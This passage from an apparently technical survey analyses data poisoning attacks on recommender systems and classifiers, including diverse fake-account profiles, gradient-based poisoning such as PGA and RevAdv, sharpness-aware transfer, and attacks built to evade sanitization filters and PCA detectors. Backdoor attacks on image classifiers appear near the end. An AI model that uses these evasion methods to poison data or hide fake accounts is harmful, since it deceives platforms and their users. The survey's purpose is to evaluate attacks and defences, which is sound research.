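Concentrating the accounts in one segment can work better than spreading them. If the system predicts from only one segment, 50 accounts concentrated among horror fans could get the film onto those fans' lists, while spreading the accounts to produce a prediction of 3.0 for everyone might not get it onto any. The diverse attack is most useful against systems that combine several segments, and for films that genuine users already rate fairly well, because those films need only a modest rise in predicted rating to make the lists.

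On MovieLens, with an attack size of 5%, an average attack made from diverse profiles raised the number of predicted ratings of 4 or more by 40% compared with the unattacked system. The ordinary average attack raised it by about 10%. Both are average attacks using the same number of accounts, so the difference is good evidence that a lack of diversity made the ordinary version less effective. Both percentages are relative to the number of high predictions before the attack, so if 2% of predictions had been 4 or more, a 40% increase would bring this only to 2.8%.

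For clustering recommenders, testing with the average attack underestimated the harm by a factor of about four on this measure. The result doesn't overturn the ranking of clustering above nearest neighbours, because that would require running the popular attack on nearest neighbours and the diverse attack on clustering, with the same budget and measure. Cheng and Hurley's explanation is also broader than their evidence. Their attack on recommenders that cluster profiles doesn't by itself establish that other model-based systems are equally vulnerable.

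The same lack of variety appeared in much later work. Li, Di and Chen reexamined existing fake-user attacks and found that a "diversity deficit" kept them from promoting an item to real users in diverse ways. The attacks also concentrated on the users least inclined towards the promoted item, who are the hardest to win over.

### Detection by principal components

Diverse profiles also made the fake accounts harder to find. One of the most accurate detectors of the time looked for a group of accounts whose ratings vary together more than those of real people do. If S(i, j) is the covariance between the ratings of accounts i and j, the detector tries to find the group C with the largest total

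Σ S(i, j), summed over all i and j in C

There are too many possible groups of accounts to check one by one, so the detector picks out the accounts that belong together using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers.

Suppose 50 fake accounts made from one recipe each have a variance of 1, and each pair has a covariance of 0.6. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, so the group's variances and covariances add up to 50 + 2,450 × 0.6 = 1,520. For 50 genuine users with the same variance and a covariance of 0.1, the total is 295, so the fakes stand out. If the attacker makes the fake accounts diverse enough to lower their covariance to 0.05, their total falls to about 173, and the detector would rate the genuine users as more suspicious.

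PCA detection performed very well against the average attack, and even against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon accounts. In these tests, the researchers told the detector how many accounts were fake, which a site's operator wouldn't know. The diverse attack is a more basic problem because it removes the high covariance that the method relies on. Cheng and Hurley found that they could easily hide their profiles from PCA-based detection while keeping the attack effective.

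Attackers often have to weaken an attack to avoid detection. For example, attackers who knew how a recommender filtered suspicious neighbours could evade the filter, but their profiles were somewhat less effective than the standard ones. The diverse attack largely avoids this trade-off because the differences between accounts both spread the harm across segments and lower the covariance.

Five years later, *Unsupervised detection of obfuscated diverse attacks in recommender systems* (2014) described a detector built for these profiles. It also uses the covariance between profiles to separate fakes from genuine users, and the paper reports high accuracy against the diverse attack. This is plausible even though the attack had defeated PCA, because genuine users share many opinions, so accounts with unusually little in common may stand out as much as accounts with too much. However, the reported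 accuracy is for an attack that the detector's designers already knew. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to match the covariance of genuine users instead of minimising it.

### How much the attacker has to know

One objection to all these attacks is that they assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker. A shop doesn't publish its algorithm or its customers' ratings, and most people who want to promote a product have no training in statistics. If this objection is right, the average attack might be a better guide to the harm a real site can expect.

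The attacks differ a great deal in how much they require:

| Attack | Algorithm it suits | What the attacker must know about the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | User-based | Which items are well known, and roughly which of them people prefer |
| Probe | User-based | A few well-known items to start from |
| Segment | Item-based | A few items that the intended audience likes |
| Favourite-item | User-based or item-based | What each individual user likes |
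| Diverse average | Clustering of users | The mean rating of every filler item |

The segment attack requires less knowledge of the ratings than the average attack. Mobasher and colleagues took their five horror films from online lists of popular horror films and thrillers. For the popular attack, an attacker can use bestseller lists and counts of good and bad reviews instead of the site's own data. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed with little of this domain knowledge.

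Knowledge of the algorithm is harder to get, but the attacker doesn't need the code or the fitted model. Knowing the broad type of recommender is enough to choose between the popular attack and the segment attack, and a wrong guess may not matter much. The segment attack also works against user-based systems, so an attacker who wants to reach a particular audience could use it without finding out whether the site runs a user-based or an item-based nearest-neighbour system.

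The objection is stronger for other attacks. The favourite-item attack requires a separate set of accounts for each person. In the power-user attack, experimenters take the most influential genuine users in a dataset, change their ratings of one item and measure the effect. They deferred the question of how an outsider could create accounts with that much influence. Cheng and Hurley's attack depends on the site clustering its users, which an outside attacker would find difficult to confirm.

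Sites also make attacks harder by requiring a person to complete each registration or by limiting how fast an account can add ratings. These measures favour designed attacks over generic ones when the designed attacks need fewer accounts for the same effect, as Lam and Riedl expected.

Some systems reveal the information that an attacker needs. Model-based recommenders designed to protect users' privacy were very robust in a test with six standard attacks. But Cheng and Hurley found that a different privacy-preserving recommender, which spreads its computation across many users, had to make some information public to work, and they used that information to design an attack on it.

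## Attacks computed by optimisation

The segment attack and the diverse attack each began when someone noticed a weakness in a recommender. A program can instead find an attack by starting from arbitrary fake ratings and repeatedly changing them in whatever direction harms the algorithm more. Li and colleagues trace this technique to a 2012 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on support vector machines, a kind of classifier, and applied it to matrix factorisation in 2016.

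### One problem inside another

Someone who alters an input to a finished model can compute what a small change does to the output. For a poisoner this is harder, because the victim fits the model afterwards, to data that already includes the poison. The attacker therefore has to solve an optimisation problem that contains a second one:

upper level: choose the poison P, within the budget, to maximise H(θ*(P))

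lower level: θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together

θ stands for the model's parameters and H for the attacker's measure of harm. When Li and colleagues attack matrix factorisation, θ contains the lists of numbers x(u) and y(i) for all users and items, and H might be the total predicted rating of a promoted film. The lower level is the recommender's ordinary fitting procedure. An optimised attack is algorithm-specific because the lower level includes the learning algorithm, and a different algorithm would generally give a different best poison.

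An attacker cannot try every possible poison. For example, there are more than 10⁸⁸ ways to choose 38 of 3,232 films for one fake account, and testing any one of them means retraining the recommender. Most attacks of this kind therefore use a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each fake rating would change the harm.

### The gradient through the training step

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of two factors. One is the effect of the fitted parameters on the harm, which is easy to compute because each prediction is an inner product. The other is the effect of a fake rating on the fitted parameters, which is difficult to compute because the parameters come from a training procedure rather than a formula.

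Li and colleagues get around this by using a property of the point where training ends. At the best fit, no small change in the parameters reduces the training loss any further. For item i, this means that (with constant factors absorbed into λ)

λ y(i) = Σ [r(u, i) − x(u) · y(i)] x(u)

where the sum runs over all accounts, genuine and fake, that have rated the item. This equation must hold both before and after a small change in a fake rating, so it determines how y(i) has to move. If the users' lists stay fixed, the effect of fake user v's rating of item i is

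∂y(i) / ∂r(v, i) = A⁻¹ x(v), where A = λI + Σ x(u) x(u)ᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. The attacker can evaluate this without retraining the model for each rating.

Suppose every list contains a single number, λ is 1, and ten genuine users and one fake have rated a film, all with x = 1. Then A is 1 + 11 = 12, and raising the fake rating by one point raises the film's number by 1/12, or about 0.08. The prediction for any user with x = 1 rises by the same amount. If 1,000 genuine users had rated the film, the effect would be about 0.001. With longer lists, the effect on genuine user u is x(u) · A⁻¹x(v), so it depends on how the fake account's hidden tastes relate to that user's. The fake account's other ratings determine its hidden tastes, so the choice of filler items matters in matrix factorisation too.

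The formula is approximate because Li and colleagues' derivative treats the genuine users' lists as constant, although training changes them. If a fake rating raises the promoted film's number, the predicted rating becomes too high for a genuine user who has already rated the film. The next round of training corrects this by adjusting that user's list, which changes the user's predicted ratings for other films and may undo part of the attack. The equation also describes only one best fit, while alternating minimisation can reach different solutions on different runs.

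Their program alternates between refitting the recommender and adjusting the fake ratings by a small step along the gradient, clipping any that fall outside the permitted scale. It optimises only the values of the ratings and chooses each fake user's items at random, because optimising the choice of items as well would make the problem much harder.

### Results against random fake users

Li and colleagues tested the optimised attack, which they call projected gradient ascent (PGA), on a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. They compared it with uniform fake users, whose items and ratings are both random. PGA changed the recommender's predictions more and was better at raising the predicted rating of a single chosen film. The results were similar on a second recommender, which completes the rating table while favouring tables with a simple underlying structure. For that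 test they used a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films because it required more computation.

They also designed a version that is harder to detect. It draws the fake ratings at random, with a probability proportional to

exp( −Σ [r(v, i) − m(i)]² / 2s(i)² + βR )

where m(i) and s(i) are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine ratings of item i, R is the harm, and β sets how much the attacker values harm over concealment. A statistical test of which items the accounts had rated distinguished the PGA accounts from genuine users (p < 0.05). With β at 0.6, the same test could not distinguish the concealed accounts (p around 0.7), and the attack did only slightly less harm. This shows that the accounts can pass one particular test, and a different test might still find them.

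Uniform fake users are a weak baseline, especially for promoting a film, because an account that rates a random handful of 27,000 films will usually not rate the promoted one. In Lam and Riedl's random attack, by contrast, every account gives the promoted film the top rating. The experiment therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not how much it improves on a sensible generic attack.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) argued that earlier attacks of this type computed the gradient inaccurately, and proposed RevAdv, an attack that computes it more accurately. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, ran PGA and RevAdv against a matrix-factorisation recommender with a budget of 1% fake users. Without an attack, 6.14% of users had at least one of five promoted films in their top 20. PGA raised this to 6.72% and RevAdv to 7.43%, more than twice the increase. Some of the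 difference may come from the attacks' goals, because RevAdv is designed to rank the promoted films above all others, while PGA is designed to raise their predicted ratings.

### Aiming at the top-ten list

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, optimised for the hit ratio instead of the predicted ratings. The hit ratio has no useful gradient, since a small change in a fake rating usually leaves every list as it was. They replaced it with a smooth approximation that adds up, over the items on each user's current list,

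g(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / b))

where d is the listed item's predicted rating minus the promoted item's, and b is 0.01. If the listed item leads by 0.05, g is about 0.99, and if it trails by 0.05, g is about 0.01. The total is thus roughly the number of listed items still ahead of the promoted one. The slope of g is steep only near d = 0, so the program concentrates on users whose lists the item has almost reached.

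Fang and colleagues also restricted the calculation to the 400 users with the most influence on predictions for the promoted item. They tested the attack on 11,534 Yelp users and 8,844 users of Amazon Digital Music, with 20 filler items per fake account. These are the hit ratios on Yelp for top-ten lists:

| Fake users | No attack | PGA of Li and colleagues | Attack of Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
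| 0.3% | 0.15% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 16.2% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 64.4% | 68.1% |

Choosing the right goal nearly tripled the hit ratio with 35 fake accounts but made little difference with 577. On the music data, the attack had a fivefold advantage at 0.3% and almost none at 5%. Two attacks can therefore look equally good in a test with a large budget even if one needs far fewer accounts to do serious harm. Most of the gain on Yelp came from aiming at the lists. An attack that used all users instead of the 400 most influential ones reached 6.2% at the smallest budget and slightly outperformed the 400-user version at 0.5%.

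Both attacks in the table are algorithm-specific, and Fang and colleagues didn't include a generic attack for comparison. After the optimisation has chosen the filler items, the program discards the optimised ratings and gives each filler a random rating around that item's mean, to make the accounts look normal. The finished accounts therefore differ from those of an ordinary average attack only in the choice of fillers. Running the two attacks side by side would have shown how much that choice contributed to the attack's effect.

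The data probably also contributed to the very high hit ratios. A Yelp item in this dataset has about 20 ratings on average, so 58 fake accounts (a budget of 0.5%) that all give an item the top rating will usually outnumber its genuine raters. In the recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked, only people who have rated an item affect its list of numbers. The matrix-factorisation recommender in Xie and colleagues' experiment also counts every missing rating as weak evidence that the user isn't interested, so thousands of genuine users keep the prediction low. This may partly explain why RevAdv, also with 1% fake users, gained only 1.3 percentage points there. The harm measured on one matrix-factorisation system may therefore be a poor guide to the harm to another.

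### A neural recommender

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The usual method needs thousands of small steps, and retraining a network for each one would take too long, so they trained a copy of the recommender with an extra term in its loss that rewarded it for promoting the chosen item. The copy imitates a successfully poisoned system, and its predictions for a fake user suggest which filler items would help to produce that result. Each time the program uses an item, it becomes less likely to choose that item again, which keeps the fake accounts diverse.

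They compared this attack with two generic attacks, random and bandwagon, and with Li and colleagues' PGA. The table shows the hit ratios for top-ten lists with 5% fake users. "Unpopular" items had fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens 100K, fewer than 10 on MovieLens 1M and fewer than 12 on the music site Last.fm.

| Data and promoted items | No attack | Better generic recipe | PGA | Attack designed for NeuMF |
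|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random items | 0.25% | 0.81% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular items | 0% | 0.25% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
| MovieLens 1M, random items | 0.17% | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens 1M, unpopular items | 0% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.60% |
| Last.fm, random items | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.10% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular items | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.18% | 1.61% |

The designed attack was the strongest in every row. For unpopular films on MovieLens 100K, its increase over the unattacked system was about eight times that of the better generic recipe. For random artists on Last.fm, with the same recommender and budget, the ratio was only 1.1. A tester therefore couldn't estimate the harm from a designed attack by multiplying a generic result by a standard factor.

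On MovieLens 1M, PGA did worse than both generic recipes for random items and worse than bandwagon for unpopular ones. One reason may be that NeuMF works differently from the model PGA was designed for. Another may be that this version of NeuMF uses only whether someone has rated an item, not the rating itself. In its original form, PGA optimises the ratings and picks the items at random, so ignoring the ratings would discard most of what the optimisation achieved. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they changed how PGA picks items.

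The attacks also differed in how much they depended on the data. When the attacker could see only 30% of the MovieLens 1M ratings, the designed attack still reached 0.92% for random items. PGA fell from 0.60% to 0.40%, while the random attack, which hardly uses the data, stayed at 0.69%. An outsider who had limited data and assumed the wrong algorithm would have done much better with the random attack than with PGA.

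### Transfer from a surrogate model

Poison computed against a surrogate may work less well on the real system, possibly no better than a generic recipe.

Huang and colleagues tested a mild form of this by changing the number of layers in NeuMF's network after computing the fake accounts. The original and changed systems were still very similar. On MovieLens 100K with 5% fake users, their attack's hit ratio for random films was almost unchanged at 1.50%, compared with 0.92% for the better generic recipe.

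Xie and colleagues used recommenders that differ more. Their surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for data such as purchases or clicks, and they retrained four other recommenders on the poisoned data. BPR learns from pairs of items, one the user chose and one they didn't. LightGCN spreads information through the network linking users and items, and SGL and SimGCL add training tasks to this approach. The table gives the share of MovieLens 1M users who had at least one of five promoted films in their top 20, with 1% fake users. The generic recipe is a variant of bandwagon that fills each account with 10% popular items and 90% random ones.

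| Recommender | No attack | Generic recipe | RevAdv | RevAdv with sharpness step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 6.30% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 2.98% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.18% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.79% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 1.67% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

RevAdv was more effective than the generic recipe on all five systems, so its advantage extended to recommenders other than the surrogate. The absolute gain was largest on the surrogate, at 1.3 percentage points. On BPR it was only 0.4 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

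Xie and colleagues conclude that the poison overfits to the surrogate. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, however, RevAdv optimised the poison for WRMF but raised WRMF's hit ratio by 13% and LightGCN's by 67%, relative to the unattacked systems. How well a transferred attack works evidently depends on how vulnerable the receiving system is as well as how closely it resembles the surrogate.

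The best surrogate depends on the system under attack. When Xie and colleagues used LightGCN as the surrogate, RevAdv's result on LightGCN itself rose from 4.91% to 5.32%, but its results on WRMF and BPR fell slightly.

DADA (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) changes the attack's objective to give more weight to easily persuaded users from different groups. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on MovieLens 1M, it did better than RevAdv on all five recommenders, reaching 5.39% on LightGCN.

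### Sharpness-aware poisoning

The last column of the table adds Xie and colleagues' own method. Instead of designing the poison for the surrogate exactly as trained, the program looks for a nearby version of the surrogate on which the poison works badly, and improves the poison against that version. This turns the two-level problem into a three-level one:

minimise over P the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ*(P) + δ)

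L is a loss that is low when the attack succeeds, δ is a change to the surrogate's parameters, and ε limits the size of δ. The method is called "sharpness-aware" because it avoids poison whose effect disappears when the parameters change slightly. The extra step increased computation time by about 4%.

The step strengthened the attack much more on some of the other recommenders than on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues report gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but these figures compare the full attack with no attack. The gains over RevAdv alone are about 30% and 5%.

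They also offer a mathematical argument. If the victim's parameters θᵥ are within a distance ε of the surrogate's, then

L(θᵥ) ≤ L(θ*) + ε‖∇L(θ*)‖ + Kε²/2

where K limits how quickly the gradient can change. Reducing the first two terms lowers the attack's worst possible loss on the victim. The weak point is the assumption about distance. In matrix factorisation, changing the sign of every number in every list leaves all the predictions the same, because the two minus signs cancel in each inner product. Two recommenders that behave identically can therefore have parameters that are very far apart. The argument helps to explain why the method might work, but the evidence that the attack transfers to different recommenders comes from the experiments.

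Xie and colleagues also ran the attacks against three defences. One removes suspicious accounts using principal component analysis (PCA), another trains the recommender with protective fake users, and the third disturbs the model's parameters during training to make it more stable. On LightGCN, the sharpness-aware attack had a top-ten hit ratio of 2.59% without a defence and 2.16% under the most effective one, while RevAdv reached only 1.86% without a defence. An operator who had tested an undefended system with RevAdv could therefore have added any of the three defences and still suffered more harm than RevAdv caused in that test.

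A plot of the accounts showed RevAdv's fakes in tight clusters and the sharpness-aware attack's fakes scattered among genuine users. PCA reduced RevAdv's hit ratio on LightGCN by only about 1% of its value and the sharpness-aware attack's by 7%, although clustered fakes might seem easier to catch. The scattered fakes did more harm overall, but these figures aren't evidence that they were better at evading PCA. Neither attack was designed with the defences in mind.

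### Does the generic recipe rank the recommenders correctly?

The same experiments give some evidence that a generic attack can fail to identify the recommender most vulnerable to an optimised one. On MovieLens 1M, the generic recipe raised LightGCN's hit ratio by 0.01 percentage points, the smallest increase among the five recommenders, while the sharpness-aware version of RevAdv raised it by 2.25 points, the largest.

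The ranking was more consistent on the other two datasets. On Gowalla, both the generic recipe and the optimised attack raised the hit ratio most for LightGCN. On Amazon-book, which has 52,643 readers, both had their largest effect on SimGCL.

On MovieLens 1M, the generic recipe had almost no effect on four of the five recommenders. The increases were smaller than the variation between runs, so the order of those four was mostly noise. The increase on SimGCL was clearer, from 1.52% to 1.67%, but the optimised attack gained less on SimGCL than on WRMF, BPR or LightGCN. A generic ranking can therefore be unreliable even when the recipe has a visible effect on one system. However, the optimised attacks all used WRMF as their surrogate, so an attack computed directly against SGL or BPR might change the order again.

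### Simple recipes that match optimised ones

Optimised attacks don't always win. The margins are often small, but there are several cases in which a simple recipe did as well or better:

| Test | Simple recipe | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuMF, MovieLens 1M, 5% fake users | Bandwagon: 0.80% | PGA: 0.60% |
| NeuMF with a changed network, Last.fm, 1% | Bandwagon: 0.25% | Attack designed for NeuMF: 0.22% |
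| NeuMF behind a detector, MovieLens 100K, 0.5% | Bandwagon: 0.32% | Attack designed for NeuMF: 0.30% |
| BPR, MovieLens 1M, 1% | Bandwagon variant: 2.98% | PGA: 2.98% |
| SimGCL, Amazon-book, 1% | Bandwagon variant: 0.198% | DADA: 0.197% |

In four of the five cases, the attacker had optimised against a model other than the one under attack. The exception is the test behind a detector, which Huang and colleagues trained separately on each attack's fake accounts. At this budget, the detector also removed many genuine users who had rated the promoted item. With 5% fake users, the designed attack again clearly did better, at 0.67% against 0.20% for the better generic recipe.

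Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The Last.fm dataset has 701 users, so a budget of 1% is seven fake accounts, and the difference between 0.22% and 0.25% is a fifth of one user per promoted artist. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on MovieLens 1M, SimGCL's hit ratio without any attack was 1.52% with one surrogate and 2.42% with the other, although the choice of surrogate can't affect an unattacked system. That difference is about as large as the effect of the strongest attack on SimGCL.

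These cases show that the label "optimised" guarantees little about an attack's strength. A test suite with one optimised attack, computed for some other model, may be no harder to pass than one with only fixed recipes. The cases don't show that generic recipes are as dangerous as designed attacks, because in the first and fourth rows a different optimised attack with the same budget did much better than the simple recipe.

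### Why a failed search is weak evidence

If an optimised attack does little harm, either the system is robust or the search was poor. On MovieLens 1M, PGA raised BPR's hit ratio only from 2.94% to 2.98%, no more than the generic recipe did. Another optimised attack, computed from the same surrogate and using the same 1% of fake users, raised it to 4.48%. A tester who had run only PGA might have wrongly concluded that optimisation couldn't hurt BPR.

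A search can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the system's robustness. The gradient may be inaccurate, as Tang, Wen and Wang argued, or it may vanish. Fang and colleagues used a function whose slope is 25 at d = 0, but if the promoted item trails by a full point on the rating scale, the slope is so small that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. A program that starts with an item far below everyone's list would get no information about which way to move, even if some set of fake accounts could lift the item to the top. The program may also settle on ratings that no small change improves, although a very different set would do far more harm. And because it treats ratings as continuous, it can lose much of its gain when it converts them back to whole stars or to a choice of which items to include.

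Testers can rule out some of these explanations. They can check that the program works by running it on a recommender known to be vulnerable, and they can repeat the search from several starting points. If they include the best generic recipe as a starting point and keep its original accounts whenever the search fails to improve on them, the result on the model used for the search can't be worse than the generic one, apart from random variation in training. If many different searches fail to improve on the generic recipe, it becomes more plausible that the system is robust, though this is still not proven.

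## Defences tested by attackers who know them

Unlike the attacks in Xie and colleagues' experiments, a defence-aware attack uses poison chosen to get past a particular defence.

Empirical defences rely on different assumptions about poison. Filtering relies on harmful training examples looking unusual, and deletes the most unusual ones before training. Robust training keeps all the data and changes the training procedure so that poison has less effect. Model repair relies on the damage leaving traces in the trained model, such as neurons that stay inactive on clean data, and tries to remove them. Robust averaging, used when many devices train a model together, relies on most of the devices being honest. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it.

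### How filters score a training example

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Each filter scores every training example by how unusual it is and deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class. They then trained the classifier on the remaining examples.

| Filter | Score of an example x with label y |
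|---|---|
| Distance | ‖x − μ(y)‖, the distance from x to the average of its class |
| Slab | The absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ(y)), which counts only distance along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits x |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | The size of the part of x that lies outside the data's main directions of variation |
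| Nearest neighbours | The distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

Here μ(y) is the average of the examples with label y, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes.

The filters can score the same example differently. Suppose a spam detector describes each email by two numbers, with the average spam email at (4, 0) and the average ordinary email at (0, 0). Two emails labelled as spam, at (4, 3) and (1, 0), are both 3 units from the spam average, so the distance filter gives them the same score. The slab filter gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 4 × 3 = 12. The second email is more harmful because it resembles ordinary email but has a spam label, which trains the detector to reject ordinary email. The loss filter would probably catch it too, since a model trained on mostly clean data would classify it as ordinary.

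All five filters compute their scores from data that already includes the poison. This matters little for the distance and slab filters, because a few examples can't move a class average far. The other three are more sensitive. For instance, an example far from the clean data has a high nearest-neighbour score if it is alone, but a score close to zero if it has five similar examples beside it. These filters are good at finding errors that occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples.

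### How the filters failed

Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to raise a classifier's error on ordinary test data while evading all five filters. They ran each filter separately and scored each attack by the lowest error it caused under any of them, so an attack had to work against all five to count as a success.

On Enron, a collection of emails for training spam detectors, the strongest attack added about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 (3%) and raised the test error from 3% to 24%. With the same percentage of poison, it raised the error from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. The filters deleted more examples than the attacker added, but most of the deleted examples were not poisoned.

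Attacks from earlier work did much less harm against the same filters, and none of the existing methods that Koh and colleagues tested could evade them. Even after they adapted one popular type of attack to stay within the limits of the distance and slab filters, it didn't raise the error on Enron above 10%. Another earlier attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had designed with those two filters in mind, also raised the error to only 10% once the loss filter was added. A tester who relied on these attacks would have underestimated the increase in error by a factor of about three.

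Coordination explains part of the difference. In the recommender attacks described earlier, fake accounts evaded the principal-component detector by differing from one another, whereas here the poisoned examples evade three of the filters by resembling one another. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for the kinds of classifier they studied and a fixed filter, grouping the poison like this doesn't reduce the harm it can do. No single property makes poison hard to detect, so we can infer little about one detector from a test of another.

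The filters did work on some data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the attack had no appreciable effect, consistent with the low limit on damage that Steinhardt and colleagues had computed for that dataset. On pictures of dogs and fish, the attack raised the error from 1% to 8%. The distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker could place examples arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters added almost nothing.

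The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues then tested attackers who were wrong about the procedure. In one test the defender stopped training after a single pass through the data, and in another used a different loss function. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. The loss filter's scores depend on the fitted model, so an attacker has to predict that model to know which examples will pass. Keeping these choices secret may therefore give a defender some protection, although Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers could compensate by leaving a wider safety margin.

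The poisoned emails also needn't be grammatical, because the classifier uses only the word counts of each email. Automated filters can't exploit this limitation of the attacks. A person who read the poisoned emails might notice them, but Koh and colleagues were interested in datasets too large for anyone to read.

### Regression and attacks that don't know the defence

An attacker may not need to know which filter a system uses, because many filters look for the same thing. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a number, such as a loan's interest rate or a house's price. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and assumed only that a defence would reject examples that fit the model badly.

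The attack balances two aims. It gives a weight of α to increasing the model's error and a weight of 1 − α to avoiding detection, so α = 1 means maximum harm and α = 0.1 means mostly stealth. The three defences were TRIM, which repeatedly selects the part of the data that the model fits best and retrains on it, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER, which looks for examples with an unusual effect on the model's parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured each defence by its gain:

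gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with one, the gain is −25%, and the operator would have been better off without the defence.

Most of the defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks. In one example, TRIM rejected several genuine examples and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting line was further from the correct one than a line trained on all the data. Some defences also had a negative gain against the most aggressive attacks unless the share of poison was small, for example below 15%. The results for neural networks were similar.

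A defence can have a negative gain even when the attack does little harm. A filter that always deletes some data does some harm even when the data is clean, and if the poison does little damage, the harm from filtering can outweigh the benefit. Without a defence, the stealthy attacks raised the error less than the aggressive ones did, so the results show only that these defences were a poor response to stealthy poison.

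The attacker's budget was also larger than the 3% in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a budget this large is realistic for data from industrial sensors, because a site often buys many devices from the same supplier, and a flaw that lets an attacker control one may let them control all of them. This argument applies much less to a website that collects reviews from separate accounts.

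The attack falls between generic and defence-aware. Its design took account of what defences such as TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER have in common, but not of their details. An attacker who knew the particular defence might have done more damage, so the results are a lower bound on the harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects examples according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there is a lot of poison. Unlike most earlier defences, it doesn't rely on the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows in advance what share of the data is poisoned.

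### The same filter against different attacks

A filter's success against one attack can be a poor guide to its performance against another, even when the attacker doesn't know the defence. Two filters for image classifiers, spectral signatures and activation clustering, illustrate this. Spectral signatures looks for images whose internal representation in the network lies far along the main direction of variation, and activation clustering groups images by the pattern of neurons they activate. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tests both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) gives figures for another attack on the same data.

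| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope (aims at one image) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with a checkerboard patch | 70% | 69% | 80% |
| Backdoor with a logo | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor with a hidden trigger) | 83% | 37% | 15% |

The figures are attack success rates. Both filters stopped Bullseye Polytope completely and gave no protection against the two visible patches. Geiping and colleagues had even given the filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

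They explain that the Bullseye Polytope attack is very easy to filter because it gathers many poisoned images around one target. The filters would have looked perfect to a developer who tested only this attack. Activation clustering achieved its low figure against Sleeper Agent while also reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 72%.

### Training against simulated poison

Robust training doesn't have to identify the poisoned examples. Adversarial training normally trains a model on inputs altered to imitate attacks on the finished model. Geiping and colleagues adapted it by altering the inputs to imitate poisoned training data instead.

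They describe the problem as a contest in which the attacker and the defender both alter the same training data:

min over P, max over Δ, of L(θ(P + Δ))

P is the attacker's poison, Δ is the defender's change to the training data, and θ(P + Δ) is the resulting model. L is low when the model gives the target image the label the attacker wants. The defender doesn't know which image is the target, so at each step of training the method splits a batch of images at random, uses one part as stand-in targets, and runs a short simulated attack on the other part. The model then trains on both parts with their original labels.

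The table shows attack success rates. "Retrained part" is the part of the model that the defender trains on poisoned data. The last two columns differ in which attack the defence simulated.

| Attack | Retrained part | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Everything | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Everything | 90% | 0% | 0% |
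| Bullseye Polytope | All layers, from a trained model | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

The last column is some of the better evidence that robustness to one attack can carry over to others. A model trained only against gradient matching, an attack meant to make a model mislabel one chosen image, also resisted four other attacks. It resisted the hidden-trigger backdoor better than a model trained against that backdoor.

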